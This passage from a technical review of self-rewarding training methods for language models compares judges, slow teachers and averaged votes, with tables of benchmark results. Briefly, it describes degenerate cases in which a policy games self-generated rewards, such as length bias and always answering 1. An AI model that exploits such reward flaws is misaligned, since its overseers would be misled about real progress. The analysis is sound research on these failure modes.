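On RewardBench, the judges' written scores under plain self-rewarding were right only about 50% of the time for Mistral 7B and 60% for the instruction-tuned version. When the written and implicit judges agreed, they were more accurate than either judge alone. For the instruction-tuned model, accuracy on agreed pairs rose over the rounds with SCIR and fell without it. However, the test leaves out pairs on which a method gives no usable verdict, so methods are scored on different pairs, and a judge can look more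 accurate by abstaining on hard ones.

### Pairing responses from different generations

The Temporal Self-Rewarding method of Wang and colleagues, which takes rejected responses from the initial model and chosen ones from a temporary future model, constrains the training pairs and leaves the judge alone. They support it with a bound on the part of the DPO gradient that separates the two responses:

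size of the gradient difference ≤ K × distance between the responses' internal representations

K depends on the pair of responses, so if K grows as they converge, the bound doesn't prove that training stalls.

Keeping the responses apart improved the policy. After two rounds, Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 21.5 for plain self-rewarding with about the same computation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 2.7 points above the best plain self-rewarding model.

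The rule does less to limit joint drift, because the current model scores both the old and the new responses. If that model overrates headings and the initial model rarely used them, the old response will often be rejected and the future one chosen, and the wide gap between them will strengthen the preference for headings. GPT-4o-mini's evaluations also showed a lasting difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses, so the pairs probably didn't reflect only the model's own biases. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the initial model's responses remain useful. Once the policy has stopped writing like its first version, penalising those responses may have little effect on it.

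### A slow teacher

Co-Rewarding applies a constraint to majority voting. A second copy of the model, the teacher, follows the policy slowly, and its votes supply the labels:

teacher = α × previous teacher + (1 − α) × current policy

The average is over the models' weights. The teacher is frozen at α = 1 and is the current policy at α = 0, so α determines where it falls between the two sides of the moving-target problem. If the policy's weights move steadily in one direction, the teacher trails by α/(1 − α) steps. If they also jitter randomly from step to step, the teacher's jitter is √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) times the policy's. With α = 0.9, the teacher is nine steps behind and has 23% of the jitter. With α = 0.99, it is 99 steps behind and has 7%.

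A slowly updated teacher delays drift but doesn't prevent it. If the policy suddenly changes for the worse and stays there, a teacher with α = 0.99 moves 63% of the way to the new policy after 100 steps and 95% after 300. During the delay, labels that still reflect the earlier policy may pull the policy back. If they don't, the teacher's labels soon reinforce the mistake.

### Averaging over possible votes

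The group-marginalized method of Wang and colleagues deals with the luck of the draw in each vote. The policy writes 32 responses to a problem and trains on 16 of them. For each of these, the method draws up to 10,000 different groups of 15 companions from the other 31 responses and records how often the response would win the vote. It treats these shares as probabilities and averages GRPO's advantage over the possible combinations of wins and losses:

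advantage = average of (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A response that wins in some groups and loses in others gets a small advantage, because the positive and negative values partly cancel. The policy therefore learns less from problems where the vote is close. A common scaling factor, between 1.15 and 1.35 in practice, then restores the usual size of the updates.

Wang and colleagues also combined their method with a slow teacher and reran Co-Rewarding for comparison. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding.

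| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.9 | 17.2 | 27.7 | 15.8 |
| Majority vote | 18.4 | 27.0 | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| Slow teacher's vote | 18.4 | 27.1 | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Averaged vote | 20.4 | 28.9 | 37.1 | 25.2 |
| Averaged vote with slow teacher | 20.8 | 30.1 | 38.0 | 26.2 |
| Answer key | 22.0 | 34.1 | 40.9 | 27.4 |

The slow teacher alone added at most 0.7 points to majority voting, while averaging added 1.7 to 2.6. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Every method could use 32 responses for its vote, which makes the comparison fair in that respect, but the Co-Rewarding figures come from researchers with a competing method.

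The common factor accounts for more than half of the averaging gain on Qwen3 8B. Without it, the average was 35.6. Rescaling each problem separately, which removes the difference between close and clear votes, gave 35.3.

Averaging also made results more repeatable. Over five runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation fell from 0.69 to 0.48 points with majority voting and from 0.76 to 0.55 with the slow teacher. Without averaging, results varied slightly more with the slow teacher than with majority voting, which is a little surprising because the slow teacher is meant to stabilise training.

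Several of the competing methods improved and then collapsed during the 211 training steps, while the averaged-vote method kept improving. The run covered about 13,500 problems, more than Shafayat and colleagues' policy had trained on when its accuracy peaked, though in fewer and larger steps. For every method, the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on 500 labelled problems, so the final scores don't show late collapses.

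When the policy's most common answer is wrong, averaging over many votes only trains the policy toward that answer more consistently. If 70% of a policy's answers to a problem are the same wrong one and the rest are right, a right response in a group of 16 wins the vote only about 5% of the time. A single vote occasionally rewards a right response by chance, but averaging removes that chance, so the policy reliably learns to avoid the right answer.

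### Agreement is not accuracy

All these checks share a weakness, because judges can agree and be wrong. If two judges have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on a set of pairs and agree on a share g of them, then

share that both get wrong = (1 + g − a₁ − a₂) / 2

Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those, so agreement is informative. If they instead agree on 92% of pairs, they are right on only 72% of those, and both are wrong on 26% of all pairs. The figures in this second case roughly match CREAM's agreement and the upper limit of its accuracy, although the two were measured on different pairs. Agreement becomes less informative as judges become more similar, so training them to agree can weaken the check that the training relies on.

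A stable preference for long responses, for example, would pass every check. Successive models would all rank by length, the written and implicit judges would pick the same winner, and an older, shorter response would easily serve as the rejected one. SCIR's responses doubled in length over three rounds, from 953 to 1,941 characters, despite the length penalty in the last round. Similarly, a policy that answers every problem with 1 wins every vote, and a slow teacher eventually gives the same answer. Anchoring the judge to its starting version, as ARCO does with a KL penalty, preserves its original errors. Restarting the policy or keeping old training data also leaves such errors in place, so correcting them requires outside labels.

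The papers differ in how well they test for shared errors:

| | Longest run | Outside tests of the policy | Outside tests of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM | 5 rounds | Answer keys | RewardBench and own responses with known rankings |
| SCIR | 3 rounds | GPT-based judges; answer keys, without gains | RewardBench |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | 2 rounds | Language-model judges and answer keys | GPT-4o-mini's scores for training pairs |
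| Averaged votes, with or without slow teacher | 211 steps | Answer keys | – |
| Round-trip training | 4 repetitions | Reference answers | Accuracy on the reverse task |

CREAM has the strongest evidence, since it tested the policy against answer keys for five rounds and came close to measuring the judge's live accuracy. SCIR's RewardBench results suggest that its judges improved, but only on a fixed test. With averaged votes, the policy did better on benchmarks and the training curves show that it kept learning for longer, but neither result shows how often the votes were right.

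Even in CREAM, agreement was a poor guide to the policy's progress. Between the third and fourth rounds, the consistency rate rose from 0.87 to 0.89 while accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the previous model with the external judge in the consistency check. After one round, this made almost no difference to Llama 3's accuracy (81.6% compared with 81.7%), but it raised accuracy from 48.8% to 50.2% for Llama 2, the weaker model, whose own judgments were less reliable.
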